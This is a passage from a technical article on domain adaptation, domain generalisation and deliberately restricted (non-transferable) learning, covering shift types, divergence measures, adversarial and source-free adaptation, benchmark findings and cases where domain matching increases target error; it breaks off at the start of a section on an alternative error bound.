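# Domain adaptation, domain generalisation and deliberately restricted transfer: opposite aims and what each implies for robustness

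## Domains, distribution shift and transfer

Machine-learning models usually work best on data that resemble their training data. An image classifier trained on photographs loses accuracy on sketches of the same objects, and a diagnostic model built at one hospital may fail at the next. Research on domain adaptation and domain generalisation aims to reduce this loss, so that what a model learns from one kind of data transfers to another. Non-transferable learning (NTL), a newer field, deliberately causes the loss so that a model works on authorised data and fails elsewhere, mainly to prevent use the model's owner has not permitted. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea and gave the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants to prevent its use by teenagers.

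The two lines of work pull in opposite directions but share a vocabulary, several mathematical tools and most of their test images.

### Domains and the ways they differ

A domain is a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs together with a labelling function $f$ that gives the correct label for each input. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) write this as a pair $\langle \mathcal{D}, f \rangle$ in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. A model is trained to do well on the source domain $\langle \mathcal{D}_S, f_S \rangle$, then used or tested on another, the target domain $\langle \mathcal{D}_T, f_T \rangle$. For a yes-or-no classifier $h$, the error in a domain is the probability that $h$ disagrees with $f$ on an input from that domain; $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ denote the source and target errors.

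Labels in practice are often noisy, since two patients with identical records can have different diagnoses. A more general notation therefore replaces $f$ with a conditional probability $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of label $y$ given input $x$. A domain is then a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the standard types by holding one factor fixed while the other changes.

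In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Suppose that 90% of the source images are taken by day and the rest at night, and that the model errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. Its source error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If 80% of the images in deployment are taken at night, the same model's error rises to 16.4%, even though the correct label for each image is unchanged.

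Label shift is a change in the label frequencies $p(y)$ while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays fixed. It suits cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. For example, a disease might give a fever to 80% of the people who have it, while 20% of healthy people also have a fever. If 10% of patients are ill, a feverish patient has only about a 31% chance (0.08/0.26) of being ill, so the rule with the fewest errors is to call everybody healthy, which is wrong for 10% of patients. If an outbreak raises the share of ill patients to 40%, the same rule is wrong for 40%, while a rule that calls only feverish patients ill would be wrong for 20%.

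In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input can have a different label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the simplest case is a moved threshold. If scores on a screening questionnaire are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the threshold for a diagnosis rises from 50 to 70, a model that learned the old threshold is wrong about everyone who scores between 50 and 70, which is 20% of people.

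These differences determine what a developer can do without new labels. Unlabelled target data can show whether the camera now records mostly night images, and can be used to estimate how common a disease has become if the original classifier was reasonably accurate. They are useless in the questionnaire example, because the scores look exactly as they did before. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat while the images stay the same, so no method could detect the change without labels. Every method must therefore assume that something stays stable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the theory of the subject as a way to state, test and exploit such assumptions, rather than a search for an algorithm that withstands every shift.

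Real shifts rarely fit one textbook category, and the categories themselves can break down. For example, no sketch is also a photograph, so the two domains may share no input on which to compare their labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift then has no determinate value. They instead use entropic optimal transport to pair each source input with nearby target inputs, and measure how far the labels differ across the pairs. They applied this to a public contest on predicting enzyme stability, with 60 enzyme families as the source and 120 others as targets. Most of the failure there came from concept shift, which is a problem for any method that corrects only the inputs. A milder shift is commonly assumed for image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain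 Generalization*, judge that in most of them a change of domain alters how the images look and probably gives little information about which label is right.

### Representations, losses and distances

Both literatures divide a neural network into two parts. A feature extractor $\Phi$ turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers $z = \Phi(x)$, called the representation, and a classifier $\Omega$ turns the representation into a prediction. The whole model is $\Omega(\Phi(x))$. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the representation has 2,048 numbers and the classifier can be a single linear layer.

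The split matters because the classifier has access to the input only through $z$. If photographs and sketches of dogs produce similar representations, a classifier fitted to photographs may also work on sketches. If the sketches' representations occupy a separate region, training can teach the classifier to give wrong answers there without changing its answers on photographs. Many adaptation methods therefore aim for an invariant representation, one whose distribution is the same in the source and target domains. Wang and colleagues instead train the representation to depend on the domain as strongly as possible.

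The baseline for all of this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. A loss function $\ell$ scores how bad each prediction is, and training adjusts the model $f$ to minimise the average over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

When there are several training domains, ERM pools their data. Its objective has no term for differences between domains, and it assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data.

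The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two distributions agree. If $P$ puts all its weight on the correct label and $Q$ is the model's prediction, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. A prediction of 90% for the correct label gives a divergence of about 0.11, and a prediction of 10% gives about 2.30. As the probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. This is harmless when training makes the divergence small, but a method that tries to make it large on the target domain, as non-transferable learning (NTL) does, needs a cap.

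KL divergence usually compares predictions with labels. To compare whole domains, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed to decide whether two samples come from different distributions. The idea is to search a family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the two samples; the size of that difference is the MMD. There is no need to carry out the search explicitly, because a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two points, gives the answer directly. With the Gaussian kernel that Wang and colleagues use, the squared MMD between source representations $z_S$ and target representations $z_T$ is

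$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|z_S - z_S'\|^2}\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|z_S - z_T\|^2}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|z_T - z_T'\|^2}\big],$$

where a prime marks a second, independent draw from the same domain. In words, it is the average similarity within each domain minus twice the average similarity between them. If all source points sit at 0 on a line and all target points at 1, the value is 1 − 2e⁻¹ + 1, or about 1.26. Identical distributions give 0, and clusters very far apart approach 2. The calculation needs samples but no class labels, which makes it convenient when the target data are unlabelled. Adaptation adds the MMD to the training loss as a quantity to shrink, and restriction rewards its growth.

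### Who has which data

Methods with similar mathematics can face quite different problems, depending on the data their users hold.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled | Unlabelled, available during training | Low error on that particular target |
| Source-free adaptation | None, only a model already trained on the source | Unlabelled | Low error on that target without the original training data |
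| Domain generalisation | Labelled, from one or more domains | None | Low error on unseen targets with one fixed model |
| Restriction (NTL) | Labelled, from the authorised domain | Target-specified: data from the unauthorised domain, usually labelled. Source-only: none | Normal accuracy on the source and very poor accuracy on the target |

The last row covers two problems. In target-specified restriction, the developer tries to make the model fail on a target domain known during training, while in source-only restriction the developer tries to make it fail on every domain except the source. A developer attempting source-only restriction has only labelled source data, as does one attempting generalisation from a single source. Both have to guess what other domains might look like, and a common approach in both fields is to create substitutes by altering the source images.

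### The shared image collections

Most of the evidence in both literatures comes from image classification. Each collection below contains several domains with the same classes, so a researcher can train on some domains and test on others.

| Collection | Domains | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Five digit sets | MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS (digits scanned from envelopes), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on varied backgrounds), SYN-D (synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds) | 10 |
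| CIFAR10 and STL10 | Two separate collections of object images, with their classes matched | 10 |
| VisDA | Its training set and its validation set | 12 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 |
| VLCS | Four photographic collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images, real-world images | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals photographed by camera traps at different locations | 10 |
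| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images, sketches | 345 |

The collections vary greatly in size, from 9,991 images in PACS to 586,575 in DomainNet in the versions Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use. Versions of the same collection also differ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take four camera locations from TerraIncognita, whereas *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey and benchmark of restriction methods, lists it as having five domains.

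Accuracy can fall sharply even between ordinary digit datasets. Wang and colleagues trained a network normally on MNIST and measured 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, 86.4% on USPS, 57.4% on MNIST-M and 33.3% on SVHN. Transfer can also be asymmetric. A network trained on MNIST-M reached 97.0% on MNIST, compared with 57.4% in the other direction, plausibly because training on cluttered backgrounds also prepares a network for plain ones.

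The two literatures' figures are not comparable even when they come from the same datasets. On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train on three domains, test on the fourth, and report 85.7% average accuracy for ERM. Hong and colleagues train on one domain and test on one other, with a different network and smaller images, and their unrestricted model reaches only 47.3% on the target. A restriction method in their benchmark therefore starts from a model that already transfers rather badly, and its drop in target accuracy should be judged against that baseline.

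### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers call a model robust in at least three senses, which differ in what changes and in who changes it.

Robustness to shift means that a model stays accurate when the data change for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera, place or style, and not because someone is trying to cause errors. It is measured with the model held fixed, using the target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$, which is the average error over inputs from the new setting. Domain adaptation and domain generalisation both aim for this robustness, though adaptation may refit the model before the test.

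Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. The attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to an image, often too small for a person to notice. The model is again fixed, but robustness is now measured by the worst case, the largest loss $\ell(h(x+\delta), y)$ over all changes below some size. Good average accuracy on sketches or night images does not guarantee that this loss is low.

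For non-transferable learning, the property that matters is the robustness of the restriction. The threat is different here because the user holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can train the model further until it works on the forbidden data. The developer therefore wants $\varepsilon_T(A(h))$ to remain high for every training procedure $A$ within the user's means. In work on language models, a similar property is called tamper resistance.

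Hong and colleagues sort these attacks by whether the user has some source data, some labelled target data, or only unlabelled target data. An attack with only unlabelled target data is source-free adaptation, the same procedure a hospital might legitimately use to fit a purchased model to its own scanner. Access to the model matters as much as data. A customer who can only send queries to a model on the developer's server cannot retrain it, so a restriction that retraining would break may still hold there.

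The property also makes sense only relative to the labelled target data and computing power a user has. A user with enough of both can ignore the delivered weights and train a new model from scratch, and no restriction can prevent that. At best, a restriction can make the delivered model no more useful for the forbidden task than starting from scratch.

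## Domain adaptation when the target is known

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can usually supply thousands of its own scans, but labelling them takes expert time. Most research on domain adaptation therefore studies the unsupervised setting, where the target data have no labels. Much of this research builds on one theorem about how far the target error can exceed the source error.

### The bound on target error

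Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for yes-or-no classifiers. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers that training could produce, such as every setting of the weights in one network. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

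The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the part that ordinary training reduces.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares the inputs of the two domains and needs no labels. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. A hat over the symbol marks an estimate from samples. Ben-David and colleagues preferred this divergence to a distance that counts every difference between two distributions, because such a distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples and includes differences that could never affect a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$.

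The third term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If it is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both domains, and training on the source is unlikely to produce a good one for the target.

The last term covers sampling error. It falls as the number $m$ of unlabelled examples from each domain grows, and rises with $v$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the set of classifiers is.

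The proof is short. Write $h^*$ for the classifier that achieves $\lambda$, and $\varepsilon(h,h^*)$ for the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. Then, leaving sampling aside,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

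The first step holds because $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. The second replaces disagreement on the target with disagreement on the source, and these differ by at most half the divergence. The third holds because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose two hospitals use the same blood test. At the first, results are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and patients above 50 are ill. At the second, results are spread evenly from 20 to 120 and patients above 60 are ill. Each classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ flags everyone above some cut-off, and training on data from the first hospital produces a cut-off of 48.

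- The source error is 2%, from the healthy patients between 48 and 50.
- Two cut-offs disagree about the patients between them. The largest gap comes from the range 0 to 20, which holds 20% of patients at the first hospital and none at the second, so half the divergence is 20%.
- Any cut-off from 50 to 60 gives errors that add up to 10% across the two hospitals, and no other does better, so $\lambda$ is 10%.

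The three terms bound the target error at 32%. The actual error is 12% and comes from the healthy patients between 48 and 60. With 10,000 unlabelled results from each hospital and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term adds another 19 points to the bound.

However, the developer cannot calculate all of this, because $\lambda$ depends on the target labels. Suppose the second hospital measures a different substance, which falls during illness, so that the patients at 60 or below are the ill ones. The unlabelled results, source error and divergence stay the same, but $\lambda$ rises to 90% and the classifier is now wrong about 88% of patients. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on the sentiment of product reviews, they assumed $\lambda$ was negligible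 because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

The bound is also too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. For the review classifiers, $v$ was 1,601 and each domain had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews, so the sampling term alone is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The term would be larger still for modern networks, which are far more flexible. The theorem has been influential because its form suggests training a model to reduce both the source error, using labels, and the divergence, using unlabelled data.

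### Making the domains hard to tell apart

Ben-David and colleagues showed that a developer can estimate a simpler version of the divergence from the error of a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. If that domain classifier has error $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$. An error of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives 0; an error of 10% gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2. The estimate tends to be too low because a better domain classifier might exist, so a small value does not prove that the domains are close.

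Domain-adversarial training turns this measurement into a training objective. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the technique, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed it in full in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They attach a domain classifier to the representation $\Phi(x)$, next to the usual classifier $\Omega$. Each training step runs as follows.

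1. Draw a batch of 128 inputs, half of them labelled source examples and half unlabelled target examples, and compute their representations.
2. Use $\Omega$ to predict the class of each source example, and calculate the class loss $L_y$.
3. Use the domain classifier to predict where each of the 128 inputs came from, and calculate the domain loss $L_d$.
4. Adjust $\Omega$ to reduce $L_y$, and the domain classifier to reduce $L_d$.
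5. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce $L_y$ and to increase $L_d$.

With $\theta$ for the feature extractor's weights, $\mu$ for the step size and $\alpha$ for the strength of adaptation, the fifth step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

The minus sign before $\alpha$ means that the feature extractor is trained to make the two domains harder to separate. Ganin and colleagues implement it with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so the model can be trained with standard software. They also raise $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1, because the domain classifier gives a noisy signal early in training.

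In a toy problem, the source was two interlocking crescents of points and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. The adversarial network classified every target point correctly, but an ordinary network did not. For a harder case, Ganin and colleagues trained on synthetic digits and tested on the SVHN house numbers. Adaptation closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between a network trained only on the source and one trained on labelled target data. The benefit was much smaller on product reviews, where accuracy averaged over twelve pairs of product types was 76.3% for the adversarial network and 76.1% for the ordinary one.

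Other methods also minimise a class loss plus $\alpha$ times an adaptation loss, but they compute the adaptation loss with a fixed formula instead of a domain classifier. One option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the source and target representations in each batch. This avoids training two networks against each other, but the result depends on the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how close two points must be to count as similar.

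Correlation alignment (CORAL) is simpler still because it compares only the covariance matrices of the two domains, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The original version transforms the source data before training a classifier on them. If there is a single feature with a standard deviation of 2 in the source and 6 in the target, it multiplies the source values by 3. With many features, it also adjusts the correlations. Deep CORAL instead adds the squared difference between the two covariance matrices to the training loss. Distributions with different shapes can have the same covariances, so CORAL can miss differences that the MMD with a Gaussian kernel would detect given enough data.

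All of these methods reduce the second term of the bound, the divergence between domains, but do not control the third, $\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ depends on the representation, reducing the divergence can even increase it. Zhao and colleagues built a case in which perfect matching raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Conversely, Ganin and colleagues note that an earlier method for the review data improved accuracy on the target even though it made the domains easier to tell apart.

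### Adapting with the model's own predictions

In self-training, a model trained on the source predicts labels for the target data. The developer then trains the model on its more confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. As the model improves on the target, more of its predictions become confident enough to use. However, training on confident mistakes can make the model more confident in them.

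Because pseudo-labels come from the model, self-training can also work without the source data. This matters when the source data are medical records or a company's private images and only the trained model can be shared. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced a well-known source-free method called source hypothesis transfer (SHOT). It keeps the source classifier $\Omega$ fixed and retrains only the feature extractor, until target images produce representations that the classifier can classify. SHOT does not measure the distance between domains. The fixed classifier substitutes for the missing source data because it retains information about where each class's representations lay.

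SHOT has two training signals. The first, information maximisation, rewards predictions that are individually confident but varied overall. If $p(x)$ is the predicted distribution over classes and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(p(x))\big] - H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(x)]\big).$$

With two classes, a model that gives each class a 50% chance for every image scores 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. A model that confidently puts every image in the same class scores 0 − 0 = 0. If it confidently puts half the images in each class, it scores 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, the best possible score. The second signal is a form of pseudo-labelling. SHOT calculates an average representation for each class from the target images, labels each image by the nearest average, and trains on those labels. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer*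 (2020) added a stage of semi-supervised learning within the target data to the method.

Information maximisation assumes that the target's classes are roughly equally common. If only 5% of the patients at a new hospital are ill, the second part of the loss favours classifying many more of them as ill. The pseudo-labels may correct this, but they come from the same model.

Test-time adaptation updates the model during use, on each new batch of target inputs. A light version changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by its average and spread. If a feature averaged 10 in the source data and averages 16 in the images from a new camera, the layer subtracts 16 instead of 10, so later layers receive values in their usual range. Some methods also take a small training step after each batch to make the predictions more confident. Test-time adaptation suits conditions that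 drift, such as fading daylight, and needs no stored target dataset. But each update uses few examples, so a batch containing only one class can distort the averages. Errors can also build up over a long run because there are no labels to check predictions against.

### How much adaptation gains

For years, these methods were hard to compare because each paper used its own training set-up. Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, demonstrated the problem by taking the published code of several methods and switching off every adaptation loss. This left only ordinary training on the source, so the programs should have given the same accuracy, but they differed considerably. Part of the advantage reported in some papers came from a deeper classifier, stronger image augmentation or several crops of each test image.

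Kalluri and colleagues then reimplemented the methods in one framework and varied the backbone, the pretrained network that serves as the feature extractor. They compared ResNet-50, the usual choice, with four newer networks of similar size, all pretrained on the same images. On the shift from real images to clip art in DomainNet, accuracy without adaptation was 44.9% with ResNet-50 and 55.5% with Swin, a type of vision transformer. Swin without adaptation was therefore slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 with the best adaptation method, which reached 54.5%. Adaptation still helped Swin, but the best method raised its accuracy by only 7% in relative terms (roughly four points), compared with 20% (roughly nine points) for ResNet-50. The ranking of methods also changed, and an older adversarial method, CDAN, came first on this shift with three of the newer backbones.

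They also tested pretraining data, and in one case adaptation did harm. The task was to recognise types of place in Asia after training on photographs from the United States. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary object images reached 34.6% without adaptation and between 26.9% and 33.0% with the four adaptation methods. All four were also worse than no adaptation with the two other pretraining sets. Pretraining on images of places raised the unadapted accuracy to 42.0%.

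More unlabelled target images made little difference. Kalluri and colleagues gave each method between 1% and 100% of the available target images. On the shift from real images to clip art, every method came within one point of its full-set accuracy with only a quarter of them. But going from half to all of the labelled source data raised target accuracy by up to 10%. They suggest that adversarial methods gain little from more target images because the domain classifier stops improving at about a quarter of the data. They did not retune the methods for each amount of data, so with better settings the extra images might have helped somewhat more.

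Kalluri and colleagues overstate the case when they treat this as a contradiction of Ben-David's theory. More unlabelled data shrink the sampling term, so the developer can estimate the divergence more precisely. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and that limit can fall while the error stays the same. The finding does suggest that, at these data sizes, the methods are not limited by a lack of target images.

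### Choosing a model without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the strength $\alpha$ and when to stop training, and a poor choice can undo the benefit. Researchers usually try several settings and keep the one with the best accuracy on labelled validation data. In unsupervised adaptation, target labels are assumed to be unavailable, but many papers have used them to choose settings anyway, and this continues. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that the methods it compares against all report their best target accuracy according to the labels.

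In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) measured how well domain adaptation methods perform when researchers choose their settings without target labels. They tested 20 methods that work on fixed features, plus a smaller group of deep networks, on images, text, tables and brain recordings. Their eight real datasets provided 51 source-target pairs. For each pair, they chose the settings on one part of the data using scores that need no target labels, then measured accuracy on another part. They also chose settings using target labels, to see how much accuracy was lost without them.

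The importance-weighting score is accuracy on labelled source data, with more weight given to examples that resemble the target. The prediction-entropy score is better for models that are confident on the target, so a model that is confidently wrong scores well. In circular validation, a model is adapted from source to target and used to predict the target labels. A second adaptation then runs from target to source using those predictions, and the score is how many of the original source labels it recovers. Ganin and colleagues had used a version of this to tune their method on the review data.

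Circular validation tracked true accuracy best in SKADA-Bench, with a correlation of 0.71, followed by importance weighting at 0.56. Prediction entropy and two other scores had correlations of 0.06 or less. Even the better scores were imprecise, since a model with a near-perfect score could have a target accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Selecting models by these scores instead of target labels lowered some methods' accuracy by up to 10%.

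Lalou and colleagues obtained the following accuracies, in per cent, for the deep methods with label-free selection. Office31 contains office objects in 31 classes, and BCI brain recordings in four.

| Training | MNIST and USPS | Office31 | Office-Home | BCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 85 | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Deep CORAL | 93 | 77 | 59 | 54 |
| MMD matching (DAN) | 86 | 75 | 56 | 53 |
| Domain-adversarial (DANN) | 90 | 79 | 59 | 41 |
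| Minimum class confusion (MCC) | 93 | 83 | 66 | 53 |
| Labelled target data | 98 | 96 | 83 | 56 |

Domain-adversarial training improved results on digits but lowered them by 13 points on brain recordings, where each domain has only 288 samples. The strongest method overall, minimum class confusion, penalises target predictions that divide their probability between classes, without matching the domains. These figures come from a single split of the data, so differences of a point or two mean little.

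Among the methods that work on fixed features, simple linear transformations did best. One of them, CORAL, raised accuracy from 54% to 62% on digits and from 59% to 73% on newsgroup posts, and changed it by at most a point on most of the other real datasets. On simulated data, CORAL raised accuracy by 10 points when the relation between inputs and labels had changed in a way that a mapping could correct, but lowered it by 14 under pure covariate shift, where the original classifier needed no correction.

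Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on medical images in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* They trained over 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, covering eleven shifts between hospitals, patient groups or types of scanner. They then used 13 scores that need no target labels to choose among the models. The best model in each pool averaged 84.5% accuracy on the target, close to the 87.5% achieved by training on labelled target data. The model chosen by the best score for each shift averaged 78.2%. Even that overstates what the scores can achieve without target labels, because identifying the best score for each shift requires them.

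No single score was reliable. One ranked the models from one algorithm almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but ranked those from another algorithm on the same data partly in reverse, at −0.42. Reliability also varied between benchmarks. You, Wang and colleagues designed deep embedded validation to give an unbiased estimate of target error (*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2026, first published in 2019). It was one of the scores with almost no correlation in SKADA-Bench, yet it and a normalised variant were among the better choices on the medical images.

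Combining scores helps somewhat. In a companion paper, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used each score to choose one model from each algorithm, averaged the chosen models' predictions, and selected the single model that agreed most with that average. Over seven shifts, this reached 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best individual score and 90.8% for selection using target labels.

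In the larger medical study, choosing the model that was most accurate on a few labelled images gave 79.5%, slightly more than the best label-free score. This took labels for 25 brain scans, or for 5% of the validation images in the other collections. Ben-David and colleagues calculated, for figures close to those of their review data, that with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples it is better to train on the target alone, however much source data is available.

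## When matching two domains makes errors worse

Adaptation sometimes gives a model a higher target error than it would have had otherwise, which researchers call negative transfer. Kalluri and colleagues found this on photographs from Asia, and Lalou and colleagues found it on brain recordings. Poor settings can cause it, but so can relying on the premise behind domain matching, that a low source error and matched representations together give a low target error. Zhao and colleagues disproved that premise with an example in which every input is a single number.

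### A perfect match with the wrong labels

In one example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. A single rule, "positive between −1/2 and 3/2", classifies every input in both domains correctly.

Suppose that training produces a feature extractor that adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both domains now lie evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of the distance between them is zero. However, the source positives are now above 1/2 and the target positives are at or below it. Any label a classifier gives to a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every classifier

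$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1.$$

A classifier with a source error of 2% therefore misclassifies 98% of target examples. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, $\lambda$ is the only large term.

A feature extractor that replaced each target input $x$ with $2-x$ would have worked. The target would still be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but its positives would be above 1/2, like those of the source. Both extractors give the same source error and match the domains equally well, so the training objective does not favour the one that works on the target.

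Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give a similar example with two features, where the label is positive whenever the second feature is. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A representation that keeps either feature alone matches the domains perfectly and allows perfect accuracy on the source, but a classifier that learned on the source to use the first feature is wrong about every target input. The labelling rule is the same in both domains, so matching can fail even under pure covariate shift.

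### Different label frequencies

Matching also causes errors when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose that 50% of patients at the source hospital are ill and 90% at the target hospital. If the representation has the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses it labels the same share $q$ of patients ill at both. Its error rate is at least $|q-0.5|$ at the source and $|0.9-q|$ at the target, and these add up to at least 40%. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore has a target error of at least 40%, however much data the developer has, because at least 40% of the target patients are ill but have the same representations as healthy source patients.

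Zhao and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers partial matching. It uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $d_Y$ be the JS distance between the label frequencies of the two domains, and $d_Z$ the distance between their representations. If $d_Y \ge d_Z$, then

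$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2.$$

For the two hospitals, $d_Y$ is about 0.38, so after exact matching the two errors add up to at least 7.3%. This lower bound is much weaker than the 40% from direct counting. It falls to 1.7% if the representations differ by 0.2, and to zero once they differ by as much as the labels do. The bound also applies when each domain has its own feature extractor.

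The theorem applies only to failures caused by a difference in label frequencies between the domains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in the one-dimensional example, half the inputs are positive in both domains, so the theorem's lower limit on the sum of the source and target errors is 0, although the actual sum is 1. They also conclude that when label frequencies differ, matching the domains while reducing the source error can only increase the target error. This is too strong, because closer matching raises the minimum possible error, but a classifier still far above that minimum can improve.

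Their experiments show both effects. They ran domain-adversarial training on four pairings of the digit sets MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose label frequencies differ somewhat. Target accuracy rose in fewer than 10 iterations and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. When they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS set, the decline became more pronounced. This second test is better evidence for the theory, because a slow decline on the original data could have other causes. A developer without target labels could not tell when to stop training from either the source accuracy or the match between domains.

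### Lost information and missing overlap

A feature extractor that makes two domains look alike usually discards whatever distinguishes them. Johansson and colleagues point out that this can make the relation between representation and label differ between the domains, even if the relation between input and label is the same in both. Suppose that two kinds of scan, A and B, have the same representation, and that A always means illness and B never does. If 90% of the scans with that representation are A at the source hospital but only 10% are at the target hospital, the chance of illness given that representation falls from 90% to 10%. This cannot happen if the representation is invertible, meaning that the original input can be recovered from it, but an invertible representation also keeps all the differences between the domains.

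Johansson and colleagues also argue that adaptation doesn't require the source and target distributions to match. If the source contains plenty of examples of everything in the target, a developer can give more weight to the source examples that are common in the target, even if the proportions differ. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, can mislead in this setting. They compared a pair of distributions in which the source covered the whole target with a pair in which it did not, and the MMD was smaller for the second pair.

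Their alternative bound on target error separates these problems:

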